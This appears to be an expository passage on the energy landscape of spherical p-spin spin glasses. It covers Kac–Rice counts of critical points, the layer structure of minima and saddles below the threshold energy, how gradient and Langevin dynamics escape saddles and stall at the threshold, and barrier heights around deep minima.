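The time needed to cross a barrier depends on the energies of a minimum and the saddle above it. One can list these points for a function of two variables, but not for the spherical 3-spin model with a thousand variables, which has about 10¹⁵² critical points on average. An exact formula still gives their average number at each energy, because the gradient and the Hessian of a Gaussian random function are themselves Gaussian.

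### The Kac–Rice formula

Take a function g of one variable and count its zeros on an interval. If g crosses zero at x₀ with slope g′(x₀), then the points near x₀ where |g| < ε form an interval of length about 2ε/|g′(x₀)|. Steep zeros take up little length and shallow ones take up more. Multiplying by |g′| and dividing by 2ε corrects for this, so that each zero counts as exactly 1. Averaging over a random g then gives

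average number of zeros = ∫ ρₓ(0) · E[ |g′(x)| given g(x) = 0 ] dx,

where ρₓ(0) is the probability density of g(x) at the value zero. Mark Kac used a formula of this kind in 1943 to count the real roots of random polynomials. A polynomial of degree n with standard Gaussian coefficients has on average about (2/π) log n + 0.626 real roots, a result that Pacco checks by simulation. At degree 1,000 that is only 5.

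Critical points are zeros of the whole gradient vector. Near one of them the gradient is a linear function of position, and its matrix is the Hessian. This linear map multiplies volumes by |det Hess|, so the region where every component of the gradient is below ε in size has volume (2ε)ᴺ/|det Hess|. The determinant therefore replaces the slope:

average number of critical points = ∫ ρₓ(0) · E[ |det Hess(x)| · 1_B(x) given gradient(x) = 0 ] dx.

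Here ρₓ(0) is the density of the whole gradient vector at zero, and 1_B(x) is 1 if x meets some further condition B and 0 otherwise. The condition can be that the energy lies in a given range, that the index equals k, or both.

The absolute value of the Hessian determinant causes most of the technical difficulty, but without it minima and saddles of index 1 would cancel in the count, because the determinant is positive at the former and negative at the latter. The signed total over all critical points is the Euler characteristic, which is the same for every smooth function on a given sphere. Pacco recounts that Bray and Moore, in an early physics calculation for the SK model, left out the absolute value on the grounds that minima dominate at low energies.

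### Why low energy means positive curvature

In the spherical p-spin model, all points of the sphere are statistically alike. The integral is therefore the area of the sphere times the integrand at any one point. What remains is the joint distribution of the energy, the gradient and the Hessian at that point, which Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random matrices and complexity of spin glasses*, computed. The gradient is independent of the other two, so requiring it to be zero does not affect them. If the energy is Nu, the Hessian has the same distribution as

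W − p u I,

where I is the identity matrix and W is a random symmetric matrix. The entries of W are independent Gaussians, apart from the symmetry, with variance p(p − 1)/N off the diagonal and twice that on it. The energy does not affect W at all. It only shifts every eigenvalue by −pu.

The shift comes from the curvature of the sphere. The energy is a homogeneous polynomial of degree p, so scaling all the spins up by a small fraction δ changes it by about pδNu. The sphere has radius √N, so moving outward changes the energy by pu√N per unit of distance. A step of length s along a tangent ends slightly outside the sphere, and returning to the sphere requires a move inward of s²/(2√N). That move changes the energy by −pu s²/2, which adds a curvature of −pu in every tangent direction. This curvature is positive when u is negative.

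For large N, the eigenvalues of a matrix like W follow Wigner's semicircle law. They fill the interval from −2√(p(p − 1)) to 2√(p(p − 1)), and their histogram has the shape of half an ellipse. The Hessian's eigenvalues have the same histogram, centred at p|u| for negative u, so their lower edge is at

p|u| − 2√(p(p − 1)).

This is zero when |u| = 2√((p − 1)/p). Auffinger and colleagues call this number E∞, and the threshold energy is −E∞ per variable. At any higher energy, a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues is negative, so typical critical points are saddles with index proportional to N. At any lower energy, the whole semicircle lies above zero, so typical critical points are minima.

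For p = 3, the semicircle of eigenvalues has radius 4.90 and its centre is at 3|u|. Half of the eigenvalues are negative at zero energy. This share falls to 14% at u = −1, 1.4% at −1.5 and 0.17% at −1.6, and reaches zero at −1.633.

The semicircle also describes the Hessian at critical points, even though the Kac–Rice formula weights each matrix by |det Hess|. This weight can only change probabilities by factors exponential in N, whereas the probability that a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues deviates from the semicircle is of order e^(−cN²) for some c > 0.

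### The complexity functions

Auffinger and colleagues removed the absolute value with an algebraic identity. The joint density of the eigenvalues of a Gaussian symmetric matrix contains the product of all the differences |λᵢ − λⱼ|. The absolute value of the determinant in the Kac–Rice formula is the product of the absolute differences between each eigenvalue and a number determined by the energy. Multiplying the two products gives the product of differences for a matrix with one more row and column, in which this number is an additional eigenvalue. If k of the original eigenvalues lie below it, it is the (k + 1)-th smallest.

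The average number of critical points of index k with energy near Nu is therefore, up to a constant factor,

(p − 1)^(N/2) · e^(−N(p − 2)u²/(4(p − 1))) · P(the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue is near u),

for an N-by-N Gaussian matrix whose semicircle runs from −E∞ to E∞. This holds for every N. The growth rates then follow from what it costs to move an eigenvalue.

Pulling the smallest eigenvalue out of the semicircle to a point u < −E∞ has probability of about e^(−N I(u)), where

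I(u) = (|u|/E∞²) √(u² − E∞²) − log( (|u| + √(u² − E∞²)) / E∞ ).

For the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue to reach u, k + 1 eigenvalues must leave the semicircle, and the cost is (k + 1) I(u). So below the threshold, the average number of critical points of index k with energy less than Nu grows like e^(NΘₖ(u)), with

Θₖ(u) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)u²/(4(p − 1)) − (k + 1) I(u).

Above the threshold, Θₖ stays constant at ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)/p. A critical point of index k there would require the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue to lie inside the semicircle, with only k eigenvalues below it. This would mean moving a fixed fraction of all the eigenvalues, and the probability of that falls like e^(−cN²). The number of critical points grows only exponentially in N, which is too slow to compensate.

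The count of all critical points, whatever their index, has the same rate as the count of minima below the threshold. Between −E∞ and 0 its rate is

Θ(u) = ½ log(p − 1) − (p − 2)u²/(4(p − 1)),

with no cost term, since there is always some eigenvalue near any point inside the semicircle. Crisanti and Sommers had derived the rate for minima in 1995 by methods from physics, and the two formulas agree.

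### Layers below the threshold

Each Θₖ falls steadily as u decreases below −E∞ and reaches zero at a single energy, −Eₖ. Each additional downhill direction lowers Θ by another I(u), so E₀ > E₁ > E₂ > …, and these constants approach E∞ as k grows.

Where Θₖ is negative, the average number of critical points of index k is exponentially small. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one exists is at most this average. This implies the layer theorem of Auffinger and colleagues, which states that for any fixed k and any ε > 0, the probability of finding a critical point of index k or more below −N(Eₖ + ε) shrinks exponentially with N.

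There are therefore no critical points below −E₀. Between −E₀ and −E₁ all the critical points are minima, between −E₁ and −E₂ they are minima and saddles of index 1, and so on up to the threshold.

For p = 3, the formula for Θₖ becomes

Θₖ(u) = 0.34657 − u²/8 − (k + 1) I(u), with E∞ = 1.63299.

Solving Θₖ = 0 numerically gives E₀ = 1.6570, E₁ = 1.6529, E₂ = 1.6503 and E₁₀ = 1.6426. The layered region is only 0.024 wide, about 1.5% of the ground-state energy, and the layer containing only minima is 0.0041 wide. Reaching another minimum from the ground state requires crossing a saddle, so the climb must be at least N(E₀ − E₁), or 0.0041 per variable.

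*Optimization of random high-dimensional functions*, a survey by Auffinger, Montanari and Subag (2022), describes the configurations with energy below a level between −E₀ and −E₁ as forming exponentially many separate connected pieces, each containing exactly one minimum.

### Numbers for 1,000 and 10,000 variables

At the threshold, Θ₀ is 0.34657 − 0.33333 = 0.01324. The following table gives e^(NΘₖ), the estimated average number of critical points below each energy when p = 3.

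| Energy per variable | Minima, N = 1,000 | Index-1 saddles, N = 1,000 | Minima, N = 10,000 | Index-1 saddles, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.655 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −1.650 | 70 | 9 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| −1.640 | 19,000 | 11,000 | 6 × 10⁴² | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| −1.633 (threshold) | 560,000 | 560,000 | 3 × 10⁵⁷ | 3 × 10⁵⁷ |

These exponentials overestimate the counts because they omit the factor that multiplies them. Auffinger and colleagues derived that factor for the total count. Below the threshold, where nearly all critical points are minima, it is of order N^(−1/2). They did not derive one for the saddles, whose counts are presumably overestimated by at least as much.

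The layers are clear at 10,000 variables. Below −1.655 the factor is about 0.01, which leaves about 2,500 minima on average and almost certainly no saddles. Below −1.650 both kinds exist, and minima outnumber index-1 saddles in the table by about 500 million to one, but this advantage disappears at the threshold.

At 1,000 variables, the factor lowers the average numbers of minima from 3, 70 and 19,000 to about 0.1, 3 and 1,000. At the threshold, the correction leaves a few tens of thousands.

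With the corrected formula, the average count reaches 1 at about −1.652, so a typical 1,000-variable instance has its ground state near that energy and not at −1.657. This is above −E₁ = −1.6529, so the layer that contains only minima in the limit is too thin to see at this size.

Some critical points above the threshold of −1.633 are still minima, because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with 1,000 rows fluctuates by about 0.01 on the energy scale. These minima are a tiny share of the critical points at their energies, but critical points are far more numerous at higher energies. Combining the exact identity with the known fluctuations of the smallest eigenvalue gives roughly 10¹⁰ minima in all, most of them near −1.60. The theorem that rules out minima above the threshold applies at a fixed distance above it as N grows, and at N = 1,000 a distance of 0.03 is still too small for its conclusion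 to hold.

### The average and the typical instance

The counts so far are averages over instances, which physicists call annealed counts. Rare instances can make this average much larger than the typical count. If one instance in a million had a billion minima below some energy and the others had none, the average would be a thousand. The typical count is called the quenched count, and its growth rate is the quenched complexity.

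When an annealed count (the expected number of critical points) tends to zero, Markov's inequality shows that there are probably none, but a large annealed count does not prove that any are likely to exist. Auffinger and colleagues could therefore use the count to show only that the ground state is no lower than −E₀. They used the Parisi formula to prove the matching upper bound, and their proof covered only even p.

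Subag (2015), in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*, settled the question for the pure model by computing the second moment, the average of the squared count. The squared count is the number of ordered pairs of critical points, so the Kac–Rice formula applies again, now to pairs. For two points with overlap r, the calculation involves two correlated Hessians, and the result depends on two competing effects. Most pairs of points on a high-dimensional sphere have overlap near zero, and the number of pairs with overlap r shrinks exponentially as r grows. But points with larger overlap have more strongly correlated energies, which makes it more likely that both are low.

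Subag proved that overlap zero wins as long as |u| is less than √(2(p − 1) log(p − 1)/(p − 2)). For p = 3 this bound is 1.6651, only slightly beyond the ground state at 1.6570. At overlap zero the two points behave almost independently, so the average number of pairs is the square of the average count. After a more precise calculation, Subag concluded that for every p of at least 3 and every energy strictly between −E₀ and −E∞,

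(average of the squared count) / (average count)² → 1.

The variance is then negligible compared with the squared average, so the count is close to its average in almost every large instance. In particular, minima exist just above −E₀, which confirms the ground-state energy for all p ≥ 3 without the Parisi formula.

Auffinger and Gold (2020), in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, showed that the number of saddles of any fixed index also concentrates around its average at energies between −Eₖ and −E∞. A typical instance therefore has about as many saddles in each layer as the formulas give. Concentration is harder to prove above the threshold. Subag and Zeitouni (2021), in *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure p-spin models at arbitrary energies*, proved it at all energies above the ground state, but only for p of at least 32. For smaller p, the second moment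 matches the squared average only in its exponential growth rate.

The lowest minima can be described more exactly still. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, reviews a theorem of his and Zeitouni's on the energies of the deepest critical points. In the limit they are scattered at random, as a Poisson process, around the level

−N E₀ + (log N)/(2c) + a constant,

where c is the slope of Θ₀ at −E₀. For p = 3, c is 0.625, so at N = 1,000 the logarithmic term raises the ground state by 5.5 units of total energy. This agrees with the estimate of −1.652 per variable. Counting upward from the bottom, the expected number of minima grows by a factor of e for every 1.6 units. The ground state is therefore typically only a unit or two lower than its nearest rivals, out of a total energy of about 1,650, and these rivals are nearly orthogonal to it. A search that reaches one of them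 has an excellent energy but has learned almost nothing about where the ground state is.

### Where the clean picture fails

The exact link between energy and curvature holds only in the pure model. A mixed model adds random polynomials of several degrees, and each degree contributes differently to the change in energy as one moves outward. The energy therefore does not determine the shift of the Hessian, and minima and saddles can occur in the same range of energies. The survey by Auffinger, Montanari and Subag gives two thresholds for mixed models, which coincide only when the model is pure.

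Averages are also less reliable for mixed models. Subag's 2015 paper points to a class of them in which, over a range of energies, the average number of critical points is exponentially large but the probability that even one exists tends to zero. For mixtures close enough to a pure model, the average still gives the right growth rate near the ground state.

### Counting when the variables are plus or minus one

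The Kac–Rice formula uses derivatives, so it does not apply when each variable is +1 or −1, but one can still count the local minima under single flips. *A simple approach to the complexity of mean field Ising spin glasses* (McKenna and Wu, November 2026) gives a direct method for doing so.

In the SK model, let Gᵢ be half the energy change from flipping spin i in a configuration σ. The configuration is a local minimum when every Gᵢ is at least zero. Each Gᵢ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance close to 1, and any two have covariance 1/N. If they were independent, all of them would be positive with probability 2^(−N), so the 2ᴺ configurations would include one local minimum on average.

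The weak correlation changes this. McKenna and Wu write each Gᵢ as an independent Gaussian number plus a common term Z/√N, where Z is a single standard Gaussian shared by all the spins. A common term of size z has probability of about e^(−Nz²/2), but it raises the chance that each Gᵢ is positive from ½ to Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian is less than z. The growth rate of the average number of local minima is therefore the largest value of

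log(2Φ(z)) − z²/2,

which is 0.1992, at z ≈ 0.506. For a thousand spins this gives about 3 × 10⁸⁶ local minima. Physicists had obtained the same number around 1980, and Addario-Berry and colleagues had already proved it for the SK model.

The new method covers many other models. For plus-or-minus-one spins with p = 3, the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of spins at a rate of 0.2956, more than twenty times the spherical model's rate of 0.0132. As p grows, the rate for plus-or-minus-one spins approaches log 2, the rate at which the number of configurations grows.

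McKenna and Wu also count local minima by energy, using the fact that in a pure model the Gᵢ always add up to −p times the energy. The number of local minima below a given energy grows at the same rate as the total number when that energy is above a critical level. Below that level, the rate falls as the energy decreases. In the SK model the critical level is about −0.506 per spin and the ground state is near −0.763, so almost all local minima are far from optimal. The critical level resembles the spherical threshold, but McKenna and Wu caution that its connection to algorithms is less clear.

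McKenna and Wu also study gapped states, in which flipping any one spin raises the energy by at least γ. They find that the average number of gapped states grows exponentially with the number of spins when γ is below about 0.703 and shrinks exponentially when γ is above it. Sellke's proof of slow mixing for the SK model used states that are nearly gapped.

These results are all annealed, so they prove that gapped states are absent above 0.703 but not that they exist below it. Proving existence would take a second-moment calculation like Subag's. Dandi, Gamarnik and Zdeborová had carried one out for a slightly different problem, in which equal numbers of spins are up and down and a few spins may violate the gap. Their threshold agrees numerically with 0.703, and such configurations exist below it.

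## Why descent passes saddles quickly and then stops

A random configuration of the spherical p-spin model has an energy near zero, far above the threshold. Typical critical points at that energy are saddles. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because the gradient vanishes at the saddle. The delay is short as long as many directions lead down, and descent stops at the energy where no such directions remain.

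### Leaving a saddle

Close to a saddle, the energy differs from its value there by about ½(λ₁a₁² + … + λ_N a_N²), where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the Hessian and aᵢ is the distance from the saddle along its eigenvector. Under gradient descent in continuous time, each distance evolves separately:

aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt)

Near a saddle, descent shrinks the distance from the saddle along uphill directions. Along a direction with curvature −κ, the distance grows like e^(κt), so moving from distance r to distance R takes time (1/κ) log(R/r). Starting a million times closer to the saddle adds only 13.8/κ to that time.

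*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of x² − y² with a step size of ¼. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5, so a point that starts at y = 10⁻⁶ reaches y = 1 after 35 steps, and one that starts at 10⁻¹² reaches it after 69.

Descent could still get stuck if it started exactly on the saddle, but noise pushes it off. At temperature T, the mean squared distance along the downhill direction after a time t is (T/κ)(e^(2κt) − 1). Making T a million times smaller delays the escape by about 6.9/κ. In a well, the same cooling would multiply the exponent of the escape time by a million.

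### Saddles as the suspected obstacle

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddles, rather than poor local minima, are the main difficulty in training neural networks. They relied on Bray and Dean's result that the energy at a critical point of a random Gaussian function of many variables is closely linked to the fraction of downhill directions. Local minima far above the ground state are therefore exponentially rare. In a small network with one hidden layer, Dauphin and colleagues also found that critical points with higher error had a larger fraction of downhill directions. But many Hessian eigenvalues were close to zero, which the random-function theory does not predict at every critical point.

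Gradient descent is slow to leave a saddle whose negative eigenvalues are close to zero. If the downhill curvature is −0.01 and the step size is ¼, the distance from the saddle grows by 0.25% per step, and a millionfold increase takes about 5,500 steps. Newton's method does worse because it divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, which reverses the step wherever the eigenvalue is negative. On x² − y², a single Newton step from any point lands exactly on the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead. The distance along every downhill direction then doubles at each step, however small the curvature, and a millionfold increase takes 20 steps.

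Lee et al. proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle that has a direction of strictly negative curvature. Their result does not limit how long descent can take to get past such saddles. Du et al. showed that this time can be exponential in the dimension d by constructing a smooth function with 2^d symmetric minima on which gradient descent passes close to d saddles, one after another.

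Descent slows down because, while the point is leaving one saddle, it also moves closer to the saddles ahead. The directions that will later lead down still lead up, so the point's coordinates along them shrink. With the rates of the previous example, these coordinates halve at each step spent leaving the earlier saddle and later grow by only 50% per step, so each saddle takes 2.7 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 8,000 times as long as the first, and the thirtieth about 4 × 10¹² times as long.

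Chi Jin and co-authors proved in 2017 that descent avoids this problem if it adds a small random vector whenever the gradient is small and it has not added one recently. For a chosen accuracy ε, this method finds a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of steps is at most of order 1/ε² times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains the dimension d.

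The dimension has so little effect because a random vector of length r in d dimensions has a component of about r/√d along any given direction. At a growth factor of 1.5 per step, making up for the factor of √d takes 17 extra steps when there are a million variables. On Du and colleagues' function, the perturbed method therefore spends about the same time at every saddle.

*Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives a bound of this kind with explicit constants. For an accuracy of 0.01, a failure probability of 5%, and a function whose smoothness constants and total possible decrease are all 1, the bound is about 3.4 billion gradient evaluations with a million variables. That is only a quarter more than with a thousand variables.

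The open questions now are how the amount of computation depends on curvature and when to stop. *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (2026) proves that its method finds an approximate local minimum with high probability, but describes its bound as too pessimistic for badly conditioned functions. Where the gradient is small, the method also cannot certify that it has found a minimum rather than a saddle unless it is given a minimum size for the negative curvature at saddles.

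All these results guarantee only that descent reaches a local minimum, or something close to one. That is enough to solve the global problem only when every local minimum is global. Du and colleagues list several matrix and tensor problems with this property. For a random energy, we also need to know how high the energy is where descent ends.

### Where the downhill directions run out

In the spherical p-spin model, the Hessian at a typical saddle has a semicircle of eigenvalues that moves upward as the energy falls. The linear calculation then shows how much energy the search gains or loses there. Release a point exactly at the saddle, at a low temperature T. After a time t, the average change in energy per variable is

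(T/2) × the average over all eigenvalues λ of (1 − e^(−2λt)).

Each uphill direction adds at most T/2 to the energy, while each downhill direction lowers it by an amount that grows exponentially with time. Uphill directions outnumber downhill ones at energies below zero, so the energy rises at first. It falls below its starting value once the average of e^(−2λt) over all directions exceeds 1.

| Energy per variable, p = 3 | Fraction of directions leading down | Time until the energy is lower than at the saddle |
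|---|---|---|
| −1 | 14% | 0.95 |
| −1.5 | 1.4% | 8.6 |
| −1.6 | 0.17% | 48 |
| −1.63 | 0.005% | about 760 |

These times depend on neither N nor T if T is low enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. They grow without limit as the energy approaches the threshold of −1.633.

Below the threshold, the whole semicircle is positive, so the average of e^(−2λt) stays below 1. The energy rises by nearly T/2 per variable and stays there, as it would in a well. A critical point below the threshold can still have one or two downhill directions. But a single direction of curvature −κ among N lowers the energy per variable by only about (T/2)e^(2κt)/N, which is negligible until t is of order (log N)/(2κ).

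### The threshold theorem

In 1993 Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan predicted that a quench, a sudden switch from a random start to a low temperature, ends at the threshold. They used the overlap between the configurations at times s and t, and a measure of how much a small push at time s shifts the configuration at time t. In the limit of infinitely many variables, these two functions of s and t satisfy a closed pair of equations that no longer contain the random coefficients.

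At long times, the solution's energy per variable tends to −E∞. The system never settles, and it ages, meaning that the longer it has run, the longer it takes to move a given distance.

In *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, Sellke (2023) proved the energy prediction for every pure p-spin model. The proof has two parts, which hold on different time scales.

The first half shows that Langevin dynamics gets down to the threshold. For any margin η, if the temperature is low enough, it reaches an energy of −E∞ + η or lower within a time independent of N, then stays at or below that level for a time e^(cN), where c is a small positive constant. This holds from every starting point, even one chosen with knowledge of the energy function, except with probability at most e^(−cN).

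Sellke distinguishes two situations above the threshold:

- If the gradient is large, the energy falls directly. Its average rate of change is −|∇H|² plus T times the sum of all curvatures, and that sum is at most a constant times N. The energy therefore falls wherever |∇H|² is larger than a constant times TN.
- If the gradient is small, the point is near a saddle at which a fixed fraction of the curvatures are clearly negative. The linear calculation then applies. After a time that depends on neither N nor T, the energy is lower by an amount of order T per variable. The terms that the quadratic approximation leaves out are only of order T^(3/2), so at low temperature the gain is larger than the error.

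Each of these stretches fails with probability exponentially small in N, so Sellke can combine exponentially many of them. The argument uses almost nothing specific to spin glasses. It shows that, for any function with suitably bounded derivatives, the dynamics descend to about the highest energy at which an approximate local minimum exists.

Because each stretch near a saddle gains only order T, the number of stretches needed grows like 1/T, and so does the proven bound on the time, in the units of the Langevin equation used here. The bound becomes infinite at zero temperature, and Sellke could not show that gradient descent without noise reaches the threshold in a time independent of N.

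The second half shows that if the starting point is independent of the energy function, the energy stays above the threshold −E∞ for any fixed length of time, again except with exponentially small probability. The independence condition is needed because a search could otherwise start in the ground state, which is already below the threshold.

To prove it, Sellke runs the dynamics on two slightly different energy functions with the same noise. If the coefficients of the two functions differ by Δ in total, the squared distance W between the two runs satisfies

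dW/dt ≤ C(W + Δ²),

so after a fixed time the runs are at most a constant times Δ apart. The end point of the search is therefore a stable function of the instance. An earlier theorem of his with Brice Huang shows that no algorithm with this kind of stability gets below −E∞.

The constant grows exponentially with the running time. The second half therefore covers a run of any fixed length, but not one whose length grows with N, even if only like log N. The theorem does not rule out the search dropping below the threshold at some point between a fixed time and e^(cN).

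A search that stops at the threshold falls only 1.5% short of the ground-state energy for p = 3, but the gap widens with p. For p = 10, the threshold is −1.897 and the ground state is near −2.135, a gap of 11%.

### Stable minima are out of reach

The prediction rested on the physical argument that low-temperature dynamics cannot find a stable minimum, one whose curvatures are all above some positive value. Huang and Sellke (2025) proved this directly in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*. They call a configuration a well if its gradient is nearly zero and all but a tiny fraction of its curvatures are at least γ > 0. If the starting point is independent of the energy function, Langevin dynamics is in such a well at any fixed time with probability at most e^(−cN). The theorem holds for every γ > 0 and every temperature, in both pure and mixed models.

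The proof compares a run with others whose starting points and noise differ slightly. At any given time, the gradient has almost the same length in every run. Suppose the first run ended in a well. The other runs end a short distance away, where the gradient should be noticeably larger because nearly every direction curves upward. The gradient lengths can agree only if the other runs are displaced from the first along the few directions that do not curve upward.

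The number of such directions is fixed, however many variables there are. If many perturbed runs moved along them, two would have to end much closer to each other than to the first run. Huang and Sellke show that this is exponentially unlikely.

The theorem also requires that the energy have no linear term favouring a particular direction. With a strong enough linear term, the landscape has only one minimum, and low-temperature Langevin dynamics finds it quickly. Huang and Sellke leave the case of weaker linear terms open.

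Together with the argument about saddles, this suggests that a search from an independent start ends up near marginal configurations, where the lower edge of the semicircle is at zero. In a pure model, the energy fixes the position of the semicircle, so all marginal configurations have the threshold energy.

### Mixed models remember their start

In a mixed model, the same condition leaves the energy free. Suppose that the energy is the sum of a degree-3 part and a degree-4 part of equal variance, with covariance N(q³ + q⁴)/2 at overlap q. Write E₃ and E₄ for the two parts per variable. Moving outward from the sphere changes them at rates proportional to 3 and 4, and the semicircle has radius 6, so a configuration is marginal when

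3E₃ + 4E₄ = −6.

The parts −0.80 and −0.90 satisfy this, with a total energy of −1.70, and so do −0.64 and −1.02, with −1.66. By the same count of critical points as before, the average number of marginal ones is exponentially large at every energy between about −1.716 and −1.644. The search can then approach different marginal points depending on how it began.

Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, found that it does. They numerically solved this model's equations for infinitely many variables, starting each run from an equilibrium configuration at some temperature T and then following gradient descent.

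The energy approached −1.6905, the value for a completely random start, when the starting temperature was about 1 or more. The excess over this value shrank like t^(−0.66), so each halving required almost tripling the elapsed time. When the starting temperature was below about 0.91, the energy fell below −1.6905, with colder starts reaching lower energies, and the final configuration also kept some overlap with the starting one.

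Langevin dynamics can reach these starts, because it equilibrates in a time independent of N down to a temperature of 0.805, where the equilibrium dynamics freezes. Between 0.805 and 0.91, cooling in two stages therefore works better than a sudden quench without crossing any barrier. The value 0.91 comes from an approximate solution, and Folena and colleagues could not say whether it marks a sharp transition.

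In the pure 3-spin model, they found no such benefit at any starting temperature above freezing. Sellke's theorem confirms this for pure models in general, since it still holds when the starting point comes from an earlier run of fixed length at a higher temperature. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) reports the same contrast in simulations with 2,000 and 4,000 variables. Colder starts led to lower energies in a model that mixes degrees 2 and 3, while descent in the pure 3-spin model stopped on average at its threshold whatever the starting temperature.

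*Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022) explains why the effect cannot be seen in the pure model. A mixed model has three separate temperatures. Below the first, descent retains memory of its starting point. At the second, equilibrium dynamics freezes. Below the third, which is lower still, the starting point already lies in a well, and descent follows that well to its bottom. In a pure model all three temperatures coincide.

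The final energy of a mixed model is harder to predict, even for a random start. Sellke's two arguments extend to mixed models but give different energies, so the true value is known only to lie between them. The standard physics formula, which assumes a single slow time scale, can also fail. For a model with 90% of its variance from a pairwise term and 10% from a degree-9 term, it gives −1.678. Researchers believe that no stable algorithm, including gradient descent run for a fixed time, can get below −1.591.

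Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, resolve the conflict by allowing several slow time scales, or a continuous range of them. The energies they calculate never fall below the limit. When a model combines a pairwise term with one of degree above 3 and the pairwise share is large enough (above 96.4% for degree 9), gradient descent reaches the limit exactly. When both terms have degree 3 or more, gradient descent always stops above the limit.

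These results are a physicists' derivation, not a theorem. Lang and colleagues assume, among other things, that when several solutions are possible, descent follows the one with the highest energy. When they integrate the full equations numerically, the solution moves towards the predicted behaviour, but very slowly.

### Down quickly, up slowly

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the barrier top has curvature −24, so a point released a millionth away from it moves 0.1 away in about half a unit of time. Climbing out of the shallow well takes about 10⁸ units at T = 0.25.

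In the 3-spin model, a search near a saddle at energy −1.5 starts to make progress after about 9 units of time, whether there are a thousand variables or a billion. A search in a minimum below the threshold has to climb to a saddle before it can reach any other minimum. Folena and colleagues describe the barriers between these minima as extensive, meaning that their height grows in proportion to the number of variables, N, so the time needed to climb them grows exponentially with N.

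Pacco expects a search that leaves a deep minimum to do so through one of the nearest index-1 saddles. The search would then be trapped for a while in higher-energy states, probably passing above the threshold, before relaxing into another deep minimum.

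## How high the barriers are in the spherical p-spin model

Descent from a random start ends near the threshold energy, which for p = 3 is 0.024 per variable above the ground state. To get lower, a noisy search has to climb out of one well after another. By the Arrhenius law, the time each climb takes grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

### The argument for climbing to the threshold

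In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues modelled the loss of a simplified neural network as a spherical spin-glass energy and argued that finding its global minimum is infeasible in practice. A search in a local minimum slightly below the threshold must pass through a saddle to find another low minimum. Saddles are exponentially rarer than minima at such energies, so to have a decent chance of finding a way across, the search must climb at least to the level where the two are equally common, which takes exponential time.

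The growth rates of minima and index-1 saddles differ by I(u), the large-deviation rate for pulling one eigenvalue out of the semicircle, which is zero only at the threshold. By this argument, the top of every barrier is at or above the threshold. For the ground state of the 3-spin model, the energy barrier is therefore at least 0.0240 per variable.

The weak step is comparing the numbers of saddles and minima over the whole sphere. To escape a well, a search needs only one low saddle on that well's rim, and the overall ratio does not determine whether such a saddle exists.

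### What the layer theorem guarantees

The layer theorem gives a rigorous lower bound on the barriers around the deepest minima, because there are no saddles below −E₁. Leaving a minimum of energy −e, with e between E₁ and E₀, requires a climb of at least e − E₁ per variable. For the ground state of the 3-spin model, this bound is 0.0041 per variable, only a sixth of the climb to the threshold.

The theorem gives no bound above −E₁ = −1.6529. A minimum at −1.6504, for example, lies higher than some of the index-1 saddles elsewhere on the sphere, so its energy alone does not rule out a saddle just above it.

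Choromanska and colleagues also state that, from any local minimum between −Eᵢ and −Eᵢ₊₁, the barrier on the way to the ground state is at least N(E₀ − Eᵢ). This does not follow from the layers. The difference E₀ − Eᵢ measures how far the local minimum lies above the ground state, so it is the least that a search going from the ground state to the local minimum would have to climb.

The stated bound is zero in the lowest layer, where the layer theorem proves a positive one. It should shrink as the starting minimum rises towards the threshold, but it grows and becomes too large for higher minima. For a minimum at −E₁₀ = −1.6426, it gives 0.0144 per variable, although the threshold is only 0.0096 above that minimum.

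### Saddles next to a given minimum

Testing the argument requires counting the saddles around one particular well. Ros, Biroli and Cammarota (2018) did this in *Complexity of Energy Barriers in Mean-Field Glassy Systems*. They picked a minimum at random from those with energy Nu₀ and used the Kac–Rice method to find the typical number of critical points with energy Nu at overlap q with it. Their energies are smaller than those used here by a factor of √2, so the figures below are converted.

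For p = 3 and energies below the threshold, their result simplifies to a growth rate of

Σ(u, q) = ½ log(2/(1 + q²)) + 3u²/8 − I(u) − [u²(1 − 3q² + 6q⁴) − 2u u₀ q³(1 + 3q²) + u₀² q⁴(3 + q²)] / (2(1 − q²)³).

At q = 0, Σ no longer depends on u₀ and equals Θ₀(u), the growth rate of the total number of minima. Most critical points have overlap near zero with the chosen minimum, and their number is the same as if that minimum were not there.

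Gheissari and Jagannath (2016), in *On the Spectral Gap of Spherical Spin Glass Dynamics*, use the fact that the energy at overlap q with a critical point of energy Nu₀ is Nu₀qᵖ plus an independent random part. For u₀ = −1.6504 and p = 3, the average energy at overlap 0.7 is only −0.57 per variable. Low-energy critical points are therefore rare at that distance from the minimum, and very close to it there are none.

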